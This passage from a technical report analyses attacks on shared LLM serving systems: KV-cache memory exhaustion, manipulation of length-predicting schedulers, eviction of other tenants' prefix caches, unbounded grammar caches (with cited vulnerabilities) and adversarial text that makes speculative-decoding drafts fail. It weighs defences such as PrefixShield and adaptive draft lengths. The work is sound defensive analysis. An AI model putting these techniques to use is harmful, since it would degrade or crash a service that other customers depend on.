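The 20- to 280-fold advantage over earlier attacks, quoted in the section on latency targets, also depends on the comparison. The ExtendAttack version of Fill and Squeeze made mean TTFT 20 times as high as the best earlier attack for each model did on Qwen3-8B, 10 times as high on Gemma3-12B and only 1.2 times as high on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the distilled model, the plain-text version was less effective than ExtendAttack alone, with a mean TTFT of 5.3 seconds compared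 with 13.3.

SGLang was easier to block in some of the tests. With Qwen3-8B, plain-text Fill and Squeeze raised mean TTFT to 42 seconds, but TPOT was only 56 milliseconds, compared with 194 in vLLM. This is probably because SGLang reserves memory in advance, which keeps new requests waiting longer but leaves running ones room to grow. On Gemma3-12B, mean TTFT was higher under LoopLLM (267 seconds) than under Fill and Squeeze (212 seconds). An attacker may therefore not need to know how full an SGLang server is.

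The attack's effect also depends on the type of ordinary traffic. Under attack, Qwen3-8B in vLLM had a mean TTFT of 11 seconds when normal users sent short instructions, but 2.6 seconds when they had longer conversations. TPOT was higher with the conversations, at 254 milliseconds against 194. A service with mostly short requests is therefore not necessarily safe from memory exhaustion.

These experiments are stronger evidence that the mechanism works than of how large the threat is. The models had only 8 to 12 billion parameters, and each GPU had only 48 GB of memory. TTFT rose sharply only once about half of the users were hostile. If a load balancer spreads requests evenly over 100 copies of a model, an attacker would need about half of the service's total traffic to reach that share on every copy. The server also had no input filter and let the model generate long answers. Llama-3.1-8B,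 which had an 8,192-token context limit and tended to stop early, showed no increase in TTFT, although its TPOT rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues passively observed a production service but didn't attack one. The service ran a model based on Qwen3-235B, with eight GPUs per copy, and its cache was at most 63% full even in the busiest period they recorded. One deployment can't show what is typical, but this one suggests that an attacker may first have to fill a lot of empty memory.

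### Spare capacity and busy hours

An operator can make memory harder to fill by using more GPUs for each copy of the model. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs share one copy of the weights, so the space for the cache grows faster than the number of GPUs. For the 8-billion-parameter example:

| 48 GB GPUs | Usable memory | Left for the cache | Compared with one GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 43 GB | 27 GB | 1 |
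| 2 | 86 GB | 70 GB | 2.6 |
| 4 | 173 GB | 157 GB | 5.8 |
| 8 | 346 GB | 330 GB | 12 |

This assumes that the cache divides evenly between the GPUs, which it can here because the model has eight key-value heads.

Wang and colleagues ran a fixed amount of hostile traffic against two, four and eight GPUs. Time to first token was much lower on four GPUs than on two, and eight neutralised the attack. The extra GPUs helped by providing spare memory, but ordinary users can fill that memory too. On eight GPUs, the attack started to work again once more than about 80 normal users were active at once. The operator therefore has to pay for memory that stays mostly empty, which conflicts with the reason for sharing GPUs.

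The attack costs less at busy times because ordinary requests are already using part of the GPU memory. Wang and colleagues replayed traffic from the BurstGPT dataset and made half of it malicious. The attack cost $3.38 in a quiet hour and $2.17 at the peak. Mean time to first token (TTFT) rose from 136 milliseconds in the quiet hour to 210 at the peak.

These delays are tiny compared with the 11 seconds in the main test, even though the hostile share was high. A mean of 210 milliseconds is well below the strictest TTFT limit in the MLPerf table, 0.5 seconds, though that limit applies to P99. The replayed traffic was light, peaking at about 115 conversations per hour. An operator whose servers are usually far from full would probably see a result closer to this one than to a 75-fold slowdown.

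### Schedulers that put short requests first

Another way to reduce head-of-line blocking is to serve short requests first. Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and three requests arrive together, taking 10, 1 and 1 seconds. If the server runs them in that order, they finish after 10, 11 and 12 seconds, an average of 11. If it runs the short ones first, they finish after 1, 2 and 12 seconds, an average of 5.

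An LLM scheduler can't measure the length of an answer in advance, but it could serve requests with shorter prompts first. *Lightweight Scheduling Policies for Continuously Batched LLM Serving Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that this works well in ordinary traffic if requests gain priority as they wait. Customers can't fake a prompt's length, but they can send a short prompt that produces a long answer. ThinkTrap's prompts were only 20 tokens long, so this rule would have put them near the front.

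Other schedulers, such as TRAIL, predict the length of the answer. TRAIL runs a small predictor on the model's internal representation of the prompt and gives priority to requests with short predicted answers. In *Jumping the Line*, Dai, Shahout and Sharif (2026) showed that a customer can exploit this by adding text to the prompt to lower the predicted answer length. Predicted lengths fell by an average of 73–83% on everyday instructions, depending on the model, but by only 7–33% on longer chat requests.

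This attacker wants faster service for their own requests, and any harm to others is a side effect. Dai and colleagues tested the attack with 5 manipulated and 20 ordinary requests at a time, on a server that could batch up to 16 requests. The manipulated requests finished 1.53 times as fast on average. The average completion time of ordinary requests hardly changed, but 43% of them took longer, and their 95th-percentile slowdown was 1.45 times. When the batch limit was 64, more than enough for all 25 requests, only 6% of ordinary requests took longer.

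Much of the attacker's gain came from shorter answers rather than from jumping the queue. The added text shortened the answers, which lets them finish sooner under any scheduler. In control runs, manipulated requests finished 1.43 times as fast with TRAIL and still 1.22 times as fast when the server ignored predictions and processed requests in order of arrival. When Dai and colleagues made every answer exactly 512 tokens long, the speedup with TRAIL fell to 1.05 times, which could be chance because they had only five sets of requests.

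The manipulation that sped up the attacker's requests also made the answers worse. For Llama-3-8B, a judge model rated the normal answers better than reference answers 84% of the time, but the manipulated ones only 23% of the time. The attacker also needed full access to the model and the predictor while preparing the text. Text prepared for one model partly worked on another, reducing predictions by an average of 25% or 59%, depending on which model it was prepared for.

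A more accurate length predictor may not solve the problem. The original predictor ranked requests poorly even without an attack. For Llama-3-8B on everyday instructions, the correlation between predicted and actual lengths was only 0.15. Dai and colleagues trained a better predictor that reached a correlation of 0.91 on test data, but manipulated text still cut its average prediction from 416 tokens to 48, while the actual answers averaged 346.

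False predictions could do more harm if the server also used them to manage memory. Stint, for example, normally evicts the request it predicts has the most left to generate. A customer who could make a long request look nearly finished might keep that request's cache in GPU memory while the server evicted other customers' requests. Stint updates its predictions as the answer grows, which should limit the effect, but neither Shi and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues tested this.

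## When tenants compete for shared caches

When a request finishes, the server usually leaves its KV cache in GPU memory until something else needs the space, in case a later prompt starts with the same text. One customer's new prompts can therefore evict cache entries that another customer was about to reuse, which slows the second customer down even if the two never have requests running at the same time.

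### How prefix caching works

A token's keys and values depend on every token before it, so the server can reuse them only if a new prompt matches an old one exactly from the first token. To find a match, the server computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each block of the prompt, usually 16 tokens, from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash (Addagada, 2026, *Governing the KV Cache*). If two prompts share their first 1,000 tokens, the server can reuse 62 full blocks, or 992 tokens, and computes the rest. If a company puts each user's name at the top of an otherwise fixed prompt, every hash changes and the server can reuse nothing.

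When memory runs short, most servers evict the least recently used (LRU) blocks, skipping any that a running request needs. In *When Fancy Eviction Fails*, Liu, Yu and Yang (2026) replayed over 20 billion tokens of traffic from two public services to compare 14 eviction policies, and hardly any did better than LRU. Most reuse came from the next turn of the same conversation, and in one service the median gap between turns was only 8.2 seconds, so a recently used block was likely to be needed again soon. But LRU ignores which customer owns a block and how long it would take to rebuild.

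### What a lost prefix costs

Addagada sent prompts with a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens to Qwen2.5-7B on an A100 GPU. TTFT was 32.8 milliseconds when the prefix was in the cache and 149.6 when it wasn't. If h is the share of requests that find the prefix there,

mean TTFT = h × 32.8 + (1 − h) × 149.6 milliseconds

Mean latency rises from 39 milliseconds at a cache hit rate of 95% to 91 at 50% and 144 at 5%. P99 latency rises much sooner, reaching about 150 milliseconds once more than 1% of requests miss the cache.

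With bigger models and longer prompts, a single cache miss can break a latency target. *kvcache wins you can see*, from the open-source serving project llm-d, reports a time to first token of 4.3 seconds for a prompt of about 10,000 tokens on Qwen3-32B, and 0.6 seconds when the same prompt arrived again. Every request with such a miss would exceed a two-second target.

The position of the uncached text also affects the delay. Liu and colleagues found that computing 8,000 tokens took longer when they followed 64,000 cached ones, because each new token must attend to all the earlier ones. Two customers with the same hit rate can therefore have quite different delays.

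Misses also add work to the queue. Suppose a server handles Addagada's requests one at a time and is busy 30% of the time at a 95% hit rate. If the hit rate falls to 50%, the same requests keep it busy 71% of the time. The M/M/1 formula from the section on latency targets then gives an average wait of about 220 milliseconds, up from 17. This is a simplification, since real servers batch requests, but it shows how customers whose prefixes are still cached can wait longer because of other customers' misses.

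### How one tenant evicts another's prefix

Under LRU, a prefix stays in the cache until new blocks have replaced everything that was used less recently. The GPU can create new blocks only as fast as it can run prefill, so

shortest time to eviction ≈ idle cache space ÷ prefill speed

Idle space excludes memory that running requests hold and prefixes that other customers keep reusing. The 48 GB GPU in the previous section had room for about 207,000 tokens. Addagada's uncached measurement implies a prefill speed of about 14,000 tokens per second. If the 48 GB GPU is equally fast and all its cache space is idle, a prefix is safe for about 15 seconds after each use. If only a fifth is idle, it's safe for 3 seconds.

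A customer who sends a request every minute is more likely to have their cached data evicted than one whose prompt arrives several times a second. As with preemption, the recomputation delays the victim rather than the tenant who caused the eviction.

Ordinary use can also fill a shared cache. In one of the services that Liu and colleagues studied, the largest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of all KV cache data. The largest session used 234 GiB, more than the GPU cache of any single server they considered.

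LRU also tends to concentrate the damage on a few victims. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RR-Evict*, point out that each new turn of a conversation refreshes its entire history at once, so all its blocks grow old together and LRU removes nearly all of them before it touches the next conversation. They model n conversations of equal size, a fraction s of them idle, and a cache with room for m. The share of idle history that the server must evict is

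q = (n − m) ÷ (n × s)

With 100 conversations, 60 of them idle, and room for 97, q is 5%. Under LRU, 5% of returning users wait for the server to recompute their whole history, and the others need no recomputation. RR-Evict takes a small piece from the end of each idle conversation in turn, so every returning user waits for the server to recompute 5% of their history. The average amount of recomputation is the same, but the P99 TTFT is far lower. In tests with banking-assistant conversations, it fell by up to 75%. Part of that reduction came from telling the server when a conversation had ended. Compared with LRU given the same information, the largest reduction was 47%. Pan and colleagues didn't test a hostile tenant.

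A simpler protection is to copy evicted blocks to a larger pool in main memory or on disk, from which the server can reload them. For the example model, a 1 TiB pool holds about 8.4 million tokens. One GPU processing new text would fill it in ten minutes, and eight GPUs sharing the pool would fill it in 75 seconds.

### Charging the tenant who fills the cache

LRU could protect victims better if it accounted for who was filling the cache. *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (Wang and Buyya, 2026), published in August, describes a system for this called PrefixShield. The attacker in its threat model is a legitimate customer who controls the content and timing of their own requests but can't touch other customers' requests or the cache's records.

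The tests covered three patterns of hostile traffic. In one-touch pollution, the attacker keeps sending new prefixes and never reuses them. Low-and-slow rotation spreads similar pressure over a longer time. In two-pass replay, the attacker sends earlier prefixes again, which makes them look worth keeping.

PrefixShield gives each tenant a balance, measured in cache blocks. The balance refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, and each new block that the tenant's requests create lowers it by one. Reusing cached blocks does not lower the balance. In the tests, a standard customer's balance refilled at 40 blocks per second up to 192. If a customer with a full balance sends three new 1,536-token prompts at once, the prompts create 288 blocks and lower the balance to -96, which takes 2.4 seconds to refill to zero.

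A tenant in debt can still use the cache, including all the space that others leave free. The debt matters only when the server has to evict something. The server then takes blocks from the tenant with the most debt relative to their contract, starting with the least reused. Reused blocks normally move into a better-protected class, but not while their owner is in debt, so replaying old prefixes doesn't help the attacker.

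The table shows the victim's average hit rate and P95 TTFT. S3-FIFO is an eviction policy that quickly drops blocks nobody has reused. The fixed quota gives each of the two tenants half the cache.

| Hostile traffic | LRU | S3-FIFO | Fixed quota | PrefixShield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-touch | 5.5%, 1,440 ms | 6.3%, 1,815 ms | 1.9%, 1,466 ms | 14.9%, 1,428 ms |
| Low-and-slow | 92.6%, 66 ms | 98.6%, 35 ms | 0%, 155 ms | 98.9%, 35 ms |
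| Two-pass replay | 92.9%, 133 ms | 94.0%, 141 ms | 26.3%, 316 ms | 96.0%, 105 ms |

Without an attack, the hit rate under LRU was 99.2% in the last two tests. Only the one-touch traffic did severe damage. Against it, PrefixShield nearly tripled the hit rate but did not noticeably improve the victim's P95 TTFT. Most of the victim's text was still missing from the cache, and the attacker's prompts also kept the GPU busy with prefill, which no eviction policy can prevent.

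The test cache was tiny, with 511 usable blocks (about 8,200 tokens), and the victim's prefixes needed 384 of those blocks. In a larger test, with 4,096 blocks and a victim that needed a similar share of the cache, PrefixShield raised the hit rate under one-touch traffic from 4.9% to 84.9%. The larger test is the best evidence for the method, though Wang and Buyya report only hit rates for it, not delays.

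PrefixShield's benefit depends on the refill rate the operator chooses. It made no difference to the victim when hostile traffic created new blocks at about half the refill rate, but it raised the victim's hit rate by 59 percentage points when that traffic created them at 4.2 times the refill rate. A standard customer in these tests could replace the whole 511-block cache every 13 seconds without going into debt, so an operator needs to set refill rates to suit the cache size and number of tenants. An attacker who could open unlimited accounts would get unlimited balances, a case Wang and Buyya exclude from their threat model.

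The overhead was small at this scale. Choosing which blocks to evict took 0.48 milliseconds on average with 512 blocks and eight tenants, and throughput didn't change at a moderate load. With 4,096 blocks and 32 tenants, the choice took 3.1 milliseconds. The 48 GB example GPU has about 13,000 blocks, so a production version would need a faster search than the prototype's scan through every candidate.

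### Fixed partitions and guaranteed minimums

A fixed quota stops one tenant from evicting another's blocks, but it had the lowest hit rate in all three tests. Each tenant had about 255 blocks, and the victim needed 384. In the low-and-slow test, the victim rotated through four prefixes, and its partition always evicted each one before its next turn, so the hit rate was zero. These results show what happens when a partition is too small. One with room for all four prefixes would have protected them completely.

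The harder problem is that the quota leaves space unused when a tenant is idle. When the other tenant sent nothing, the active tenant's hit rate was 99.3% under both LRU and PrefixShield, but 18.2% under the quota. Its P95 TTFT was 38 milliseconds under LRU and 277 milliseconds under the quota, even though half the cache was empty.

*Delta Fair Sharing* (2026) proposes a compromise for storage systems. Each client has a guaranteed minimum amount of cache, and the eviction search skips any client at or below its minimum. Space above the minimums stays shared. An LLM operator could use the same rule to protect the system prompts of customers with strict latency targets, but the guarantees can't total more than the cache's capacity. In these tests, guaranteeing the victim 384 blocks would have left 127 for everyone else.

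### What full isolation costs

Besides partitioning the cache space, operators can stop tenants from reusing each other's cached text. They do this for privacy, because a fast first token can reveal that someone else recently sent the same prompt. They usually add a secret value for each tenant, called a salt, to the first block's hash, so that identical prompts from different tenants never match.

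Salting doesn't prevent eviction. PrefixShield's tests already kept each tenant's lookups separate, and the attacks still worked because all tenants' blocks shared the same memory. Salting can also make memory scarcer. If 100 tenants use the same 2,000-token system prompt, a cache without salts stores it once, in 125 blocks. With a different salt for each tenant, it stores 100 copies in 12,500 blocks, nearly all of the example GPU's cache.

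Isolating customers' caches loses more reuse when their prompts have more text in common. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou et al., 2026) tested five mixes of traffic. Isolation lost no reuse when users repeated only their own prompts, but it cut the hit rate to zero when all the reuse was between users. The paper also reports that OpenAI isolates its cache by organization and Anthropic by workspace, so both have already given up reuse between customers. vLLM shares its cache by default.

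Two proposals aim to recover some of the loss. CacheSolidarity lets users share a prefix until a second user reuses it, then restricts what others can reuse beyond that point. Its average TTFT stayed within 6% of a fully shared cache's across the models tested. Addagada suggests adding the salt only where private text begins. In an estimate not yet tested by measurement, Addagada puts TTFT at 41 milliseconds for a 2,000-token shared prompt with 119 private tokens, which would keep about 93% of the benefit of sharing.

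However, *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) showed in November that CacheSolidarity still leaks. A cache hit also speeds up the requests queued behind it, so an attacker can detect the hit from their timing. Hiding this signal with random delays would add an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each response, depending on the text and setup. Delays at the upper end would exceed every TTFT limit in the MLPerf table, so the defence would have the same effect as a denial-of-service attack. Sun and Xiao recommend a salt for each group of users who trust each other. An operator who follows this advice should remeasure the hit rate and set latency targets and capacity from the new figure.

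### A cache without a size limit

Prefix caches have a fixed size, so hostile traffic can only change what is in them. But vLLM's cache of output grammars had no size limit, so an attacker could use it to bring down the server.

Customers often want answers in a fixed format and send a schema that describes it. The XGrammar library compiles the schema into a grammar that restricts which tokens the model can choose at each step. Compiling takes time, so XGrammar cached the result for each new schema in the server's main memory. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025), a stream of very short requests with unique schemas could use up all the system's memory. A limit on output tokens wouldn't have helped much, because the requests needed very little output.

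The flaw affects vLLM versions 0.6.5 through 0.8.3 and is fixed in 0.8.4. The advisory rates it 6.5 out of 10 and lists no workaround except keeping untrusted users away from the server. With vLLM's older V0 engine, changing the default grammar library didn't prevent the attack, because a customer could still select XGrammar in the request. Operators who use XGrammar in other software need XGrammar 0.1.18 or later, according to *CVE-2025-32381* (2025) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

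vLLM now limits this cache to 512 MB by default, enough for roughly 1,000 schemas. Unique schemas should then at worst displace other customers' grammars, which the server has to compile again. That is the same kind of competition as in the prefix cache, and much less serious than a crash.

Outlines, another grammar library, had a similar flaw in the V0 engine, but its cache was on disk. OSV's *GHSA-mgrm-fgjv-mhv8* describes how unique schemas could fill the file system. vLLM's developers fixed this by turning the cache off by default. The setting that turns it back on carries a warning that the cache is still unbounded and is unsafe if users might be malicious.

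Limiting the cache doesn't limit the time it takes to compile a new entry. Customers can also specify a format with a regular expression, a compact description of a text pattern, and some expressions take exponentially long to compile. The security tracker for NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw that let a single such request hang a vLLM worker indefinitely. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.24.0 and now stops compiling after five seconds by default.

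## When speculative decoding stops saving time

A cache miss mainly delays the first token of an answer, while failed speculation slows down the tokens after it. If the drafter predicts an answer badly, the main model needs more passes to write it. The answer stays just as good, because the main model checks every drafted token before accepting it.

### How the server accepts or rejects a draft

The drafter can be a separate small model, a few extra layers attached to the main model, or a routine that copies phrases from the prompt. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) sets out the standard procedure, which the server repeats until the answer is complete:

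1. The drafter proposes g tokens, one after another.
2. The main model processes the whole draft in one pass, which gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. The server accepts drafted tokens in order until it rejects one. It discards the rest, because they continue a text that no longer exists.
4. The main model supplies one more token, which either replaces the rejected one or follows a fully accepted draft.

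Each pass therefore yields at least one token, as in ordinary decoding.

If the main model always picks its most likely token, the server accepts a drafted token only when it matches that choice. Services often sample tokens randomly from the model's probabilities instead, which requires an acceptance rule that preserves those probabilities. If the main model gives a token probability p and the drafter gives it q, the server accepts the token with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, it draws the replacement only from tokens for which p is larger than q, in proportion to p − q.

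Suppose the next token can only be A or B. The main model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the drafter 0.8 and 0.2. The drafter proposes A 80% of the time, and the server accepts it with probability 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, so A appears 60% of the time. The server always accepts B, which the drafter proposes 20% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, the server rejects A and uses B instead, so B appears 40% of the time in total, and both shares match the main model's probabilities.

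Some methods relax this rule. *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) points out that when Medusa and Hydra, two methods that add prediction layers to the main model, sample at random, they accept any drafted token that is likely enough under the main model. This changes the output probabilities.

### What a falling acceptance rate costs

The fourth drafted token is useful only if the server also accepts the first three. If it accepts each token with probability a, the average number of tokens per pass is

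1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose that drafting one token takes a fraction c of the time of a main-model pass, and that checking a draft takes no longer than an ordinary pass. Then

speedup = tokens per pass ÷ (1 + g × c)

With four drafted tokens and a drafter that costs 5% of a main-model pass, the divisor is 1.2.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
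| 0.8 | 3.36 | 2.80 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 1.92 |
| 0.4 | 1.65 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Epoch AI estimates typical acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 removes almost a third of the decoding speed, so an attacker doesn't have to get every draft rejected. Below about 0.17, decoding is slower than without speculation.

Jones and colleagues conclude that an attack can at most remove the speedup and leave generation slightly slower than ordinary decoding. That is right for the fast drafter in this example, but other drafters can take much longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that drafting a token took about 12.5% as long as a main-model pass for a 70-billion-parameter model, and an estimated 37.5% as long for an 8-billion-parameter one. If every draft had three tokens and all were rejected, the 8-billion-parameter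 model would take about 2.1 times (1 + 3 × 0.375) as long per token as it would without speculation.

### Why load matters

The formula assumes that checking a draft adds no time, which is roughly true only while the GPU is waiting for memory. *TableTune* (Malvankar, Castro and Mitchell, 2026) reports that an H100 GPU reaches its computing limit at about 300 tokens per step. With four drafted tokens, each request puts five tokens into a step, so about 60 requests reach that limit. Beyond that point, rejected tokens take computing time away from useful ones.

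Speculative decoding can slow a server down even without an attacker. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured one drafting method in vLLM on school mathematics problems, and its speedup fell from 1.73× with one request to 1.21× with 128. In *AgentSpec* (2026), which ran a coding agent in vLLM, speculation was slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. *JS²* (2026) reports that at large enough batch sizes, drafting even one token can slow the server down. The batch size at which speculation stops saving time depends on the model, GPU and drafter, so an operator has to measure it.

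Malvankar and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on the worst case, though they weren't studying attacks. They timed decoding steps in a vLLM test mode that drafts and checks tokens as usual but rejects every draft. On an H100 running Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, drafting three tokens made a step 61% longer than it was without speculation when there was one request, and 31% longer when there were 128. TPOT would thus rise from 4.7 to about 7.6 milliseconds with one request and from 19.7 to about 25.8 with 128. The penalty is larger with one request because the GPU has to read the weights of extra experts for the drafted tokens. In a large batch, it already reads most of those weights for other requests.

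### Attacks that make drafts fail

Three papers from 2026 describe attacks on acceptance that use an automated search to find a short text that makes the drafter and the main model disagree. The search requires full access to a copy of the main model and access to at least the drafter's proposals. After the search is finished, the attacker only has to submit text.

*Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) prepares a separate text for each prompt. ADSD, the attack in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026), reuses one text across prompts. Both are designed to keep the answers normal so that nobody notices the attack. Speedbump, published by Jones and colleagues in October, targets applications that process other people's documents, such as news summarisers, and its main version ignores the quality of the answer.

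The table shows average reductions. Accepted length is the average number of tokens per pass.

| Attack | Main models | Fall in accepted length | Fall in decoding speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistletoe | Vicuna 7B and 13B | 27–29% | 48–52% |
| ADSD | Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 70B | 20–39% | 19–39% |
| Speedbump | Vicuna 13B | 10–43% | 12–37% |

Sun and colleagues probably overstate Mistletoe's effect on speed. They report that Medusa, with no attack, had a speedup of 3.39 and an accepted length of 2.51 on mathematics problems, but a pass that yields 2.5 tokens can't make decoding more than 2.5 times as fast. Jones and colleagues tested the same method and model on the same kind of problems and got a plausible speedup of 2.02 with an accepted length of 2.65. Sun and colleagues may have compared speculation with an unusually slow version of ordinary decoding. The fall in accepted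 length under attack doesn't depend on that comparison, and it suggests that Mistletoe slows decoding by a little over a quarter.

The ADSD results also need careful interpretation. On mathematics problems, the average time per answer rose by 62%, from 26.1 to 42.3 seconds, and decoding speed fell by 36%, which accounts for most of the increase. On programming problems, time per answer rose by 142%, but speed fell by only 31%. Judging by the reported times and speeds, the attacked programming answers were about two-thirds longer, so much of the delay came from extra tokens rather than failed drafts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't match answer lengths.

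The speed of EAGLE-3, a drafting method that reads the main model's internal values, also reportedly fell by 77% under attack. Its accepted length was 0.91, although a pass always yields at least one token. Accepted length must have been measured differently there, so that result isn't comparable with the others.

Speedbump's strongest result was also against EAGLE-3, on news summaries. Accepted length fell from 5.68 to 1.77, so the main model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. The speedup fell from 3.40x to 1.42x. When the model sampled at random, the speedup fell from 2.78x to 0.96x, which means decoding was slightly slower than it would have been without speculation. Programming tasks were much harder to attack, and for several methods the prepared text did no more damage than random tokens.

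### How practical these attacks are

An attacker needs to know or guess which main model the service runs. Speedbump texts that Jones and colleagues prepared for one Vicuna model often had little effect on the other, even though the two are closely related. Changing only the drafter gives less protection, since texts prepared against one drafter often worked against others with the same main model. This is because the texts mostly changed what the main model wrote.

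The attack also depends on where the attacker can place the text. ADSD puts it after the marker that opens the model's turn, so it acts as the beginning of the answer. A service that doesn't let customers write the start of the model's answer would block this form of the attack. Speedbump puts its text inside the document being processed, which is more realistic for an outside attacker.

The papers disagree about whether these attacks can stay hidden. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy on mathematics problems fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. But when they used the same text on news articles, the summaries' word overlap score against reference summaries fell by almost four-fifths. Jones and colleagues added a penalty for changing the main model's output. In all but one of the setups they tested, this restored 70–93% of the lost accuracy but undid 66–95% of the reduction in accepted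 length. This suggests that an attack strong enough to matter will often make the answers worse too, though their test covered only one task and one kind of penalty, so it doesn't rule out a better method.

A paying customer may also have little reason to mount this attack. In the example with four drafted tokens, an acceptance rate of 0.8 gives 3.36 tokens per pass, so an attack that gets every draft rejected multiplies the passes per token by 3.36. The customer could cause about as many passes by buying 3.36 times as many ordinary tokens. The attack is more useful if the service caps answer length, or if the attacker plants the text in a document that someone else pays to process.

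### Whether other customers slow down

None of the three papers measured the delay to other users in the same batch or tested a serving engine under load. Jones and colleagues ran one request at a time on a research framework, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues assert that one hostile prompt can slow down other users, but they measured only the attacked requests. Sun and colleagues report only the speed of the attacked prompts.

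Testing one request at a time could overstate or understate an attack's effect. Speculation helps most when the GPU is nearly idle, so an attack has less speedup to remove on a busy server. But the wasted work can also slow other requests there. *FactorSpec* (2026) notes that the engine checks every request in a step at the same draft length, so a request whose drafts keep failing takes up as much of the step as one whose drafts succeed.

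Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, come closest to the missing experiment. They sent requests to vLLM at increasing rates and overrode its acceptance rule to set acceptance anywhere from 50% to 100%. Average latency closely followed

latency = C₁ ÷ (1 − R × C₂)

where R is the number of requests per second, C₁ is the latency of a request on an otherwise empty server, and C₂ measures how much each request adds to the load. Lower acceptance raised both C₁ and C₂. Every request in a test had the same acceptance rate, so there were no unaffected users to observe, but the formula allows a rough estimate of how they would fare.

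Suppose R × C₂ is 0.6 and nearly all of it comes from decoding. An attack then lowers acceptance from 0.8 to 0.4 for a fifth of the requests. Those requests need about twice as many passes (3.36 ÷ 1.65 = 2.04), so they stay in the batch for longer and R × C₂ rises to

0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.04) = 0.725

Each pass then takes (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.725) = 1.45 times as long. Other customers wait about 45% longer for each token, although the server accepts their drafts as often as before. If the attack affected every request, R × C₂ would exceed 1 and the server couldn't keep up. These figures assume that the server keeps drafting four tokens however few it accepts.

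### Adapting the draft length

An operator can limit the damage by drafting fewer tokens, or none, when speculation isn't saving time, but this can't restore the lost speedup. In the example with the fast drafter, turning speculation off at an acceptance rate of 0.1 raises the speed from 0.93 to 1 times ordinary decoding, still far below the usual 2.8. The operator therefore needs enough capacity to run without speculation, and a TPOT target that the service can meet without it.

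Many systems adjust draft length based on load alone. vLLM's *Dynamic Speculative Decoding* lets the operator write a table of draft lengths, for example three tokens for up to 64 concurrent requests, one for up to 128 and none above that. Attackers can't exploit speculation above 128 requests because the service has turned it off. But with 64 or fewer, the service keeps drafting three tokens at a time even if it rejects every draft.

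The TableTune controller also reacts to acceptance. It counts how many drafted tokens vLLM accepts at each position, works out which draft length would produce the most tokens per second, and updates the table. In one test, an outdated table reduced throughput by 10.8% after the type of prompt changed, and the controller recovered 96% of that loss. Malvankar and colleagues used ordinary prompts and didn't test an attack.

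By default, the controller chooses only from the draft lengths in its starting table, so it can turn speculation off during an attack only if the table includes zero. The table that Malvankar and colleagues tuned for an H100 contains only two and three. Once the draft length is zero, the controller gets no data on whether drafts would succeed, so it needs occasional test drafts to detect that the attack has ended.

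Acceptance also varies in ordinary traffic, which makes an attack harder to recognise. With three drafted tokens, Malvankar and colleagues measured 2.43 tokens per pass on mathematics and 1.81 on translation. That 26% drop is about as large as Mistletoe's average effect, so a single threshold could flag every customer who translates documents. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing each request with a baseline for similar prompts and turning speculation off if acceptance drops sharply. They didn't test this, and the first attacked request would still be slow.

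Turning speculation off when average acceptance falls can also spread the harm to other customers. A proposed or recent code change to NVIDIA's serving library, TensorRT-LLM, permanently disables speculation when the average accepted length over recent requests falls too low. If enough hostile requests lowered that average, every customer would lose the speedup until the operator turned speculation back on. *Speculative Decoding*, an undated page of NVIDIA's documentation, states that the library can't turn speculation off dynamically, so operators should check their own version.

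Adapting to each request separately would be fairer. *FASER* (2026) chooses a draft length for each request from its recent acceptance and the current load. One long draft can then hold up the rest of the batch, so *DSDE* (Yang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on draft length to reduce such delays. A method introduced in vLLM (2026) estimates each drafted token's chance of acceptance and decides at every step how much of the draft to check. This could avoid much of the wasted checking, but an attacker might find text that makes the estimates too optimistic. No published work tests any of these methods against the three attacks. Jones and colleagues switched off adaptive drafting for one of their decoders because it would have changed the draft length in response to the attack.

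### A crash in the speculation code

Speculative decoding also adds complicated code to the server, and a bug there can do far more damage than rejected drafts. NVD's *CVE-2026-54234 Detail*, a July 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a bug in vLLM. Certain combinations of valid requests could make the code that replaces rejected tokens produce a token ID just outside the model's vocabulary. The server later fed an invalid ID back into the drafter, which crashed the worker process. All requests in progress failed, and the service stayed down for every customer until the worker restarted.

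Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needs no account if the affected network interface is open to the public. Several of Red Hat's AI products include the vulnerable code. vLLM fixed it in version 0.24.0. For operators who can't update yet, Red Hat recommends restricting the interface to trusted clients. Turning off speculative decoding should also avoid the bug, which occurs only in speculative workloads, but neither advisory lists this as a workaround.

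GitHub's *GHSA-83VM-P52W-F9PW* (2026) describes a similar bug in another of vLLM's drafting methods. A single request with a common setting could crash the server until vLLM fixed the bug in version 0.20.0. Monitoring acceptance wouldn't have prevented either crash.

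## Testing a deployment and detecting overload

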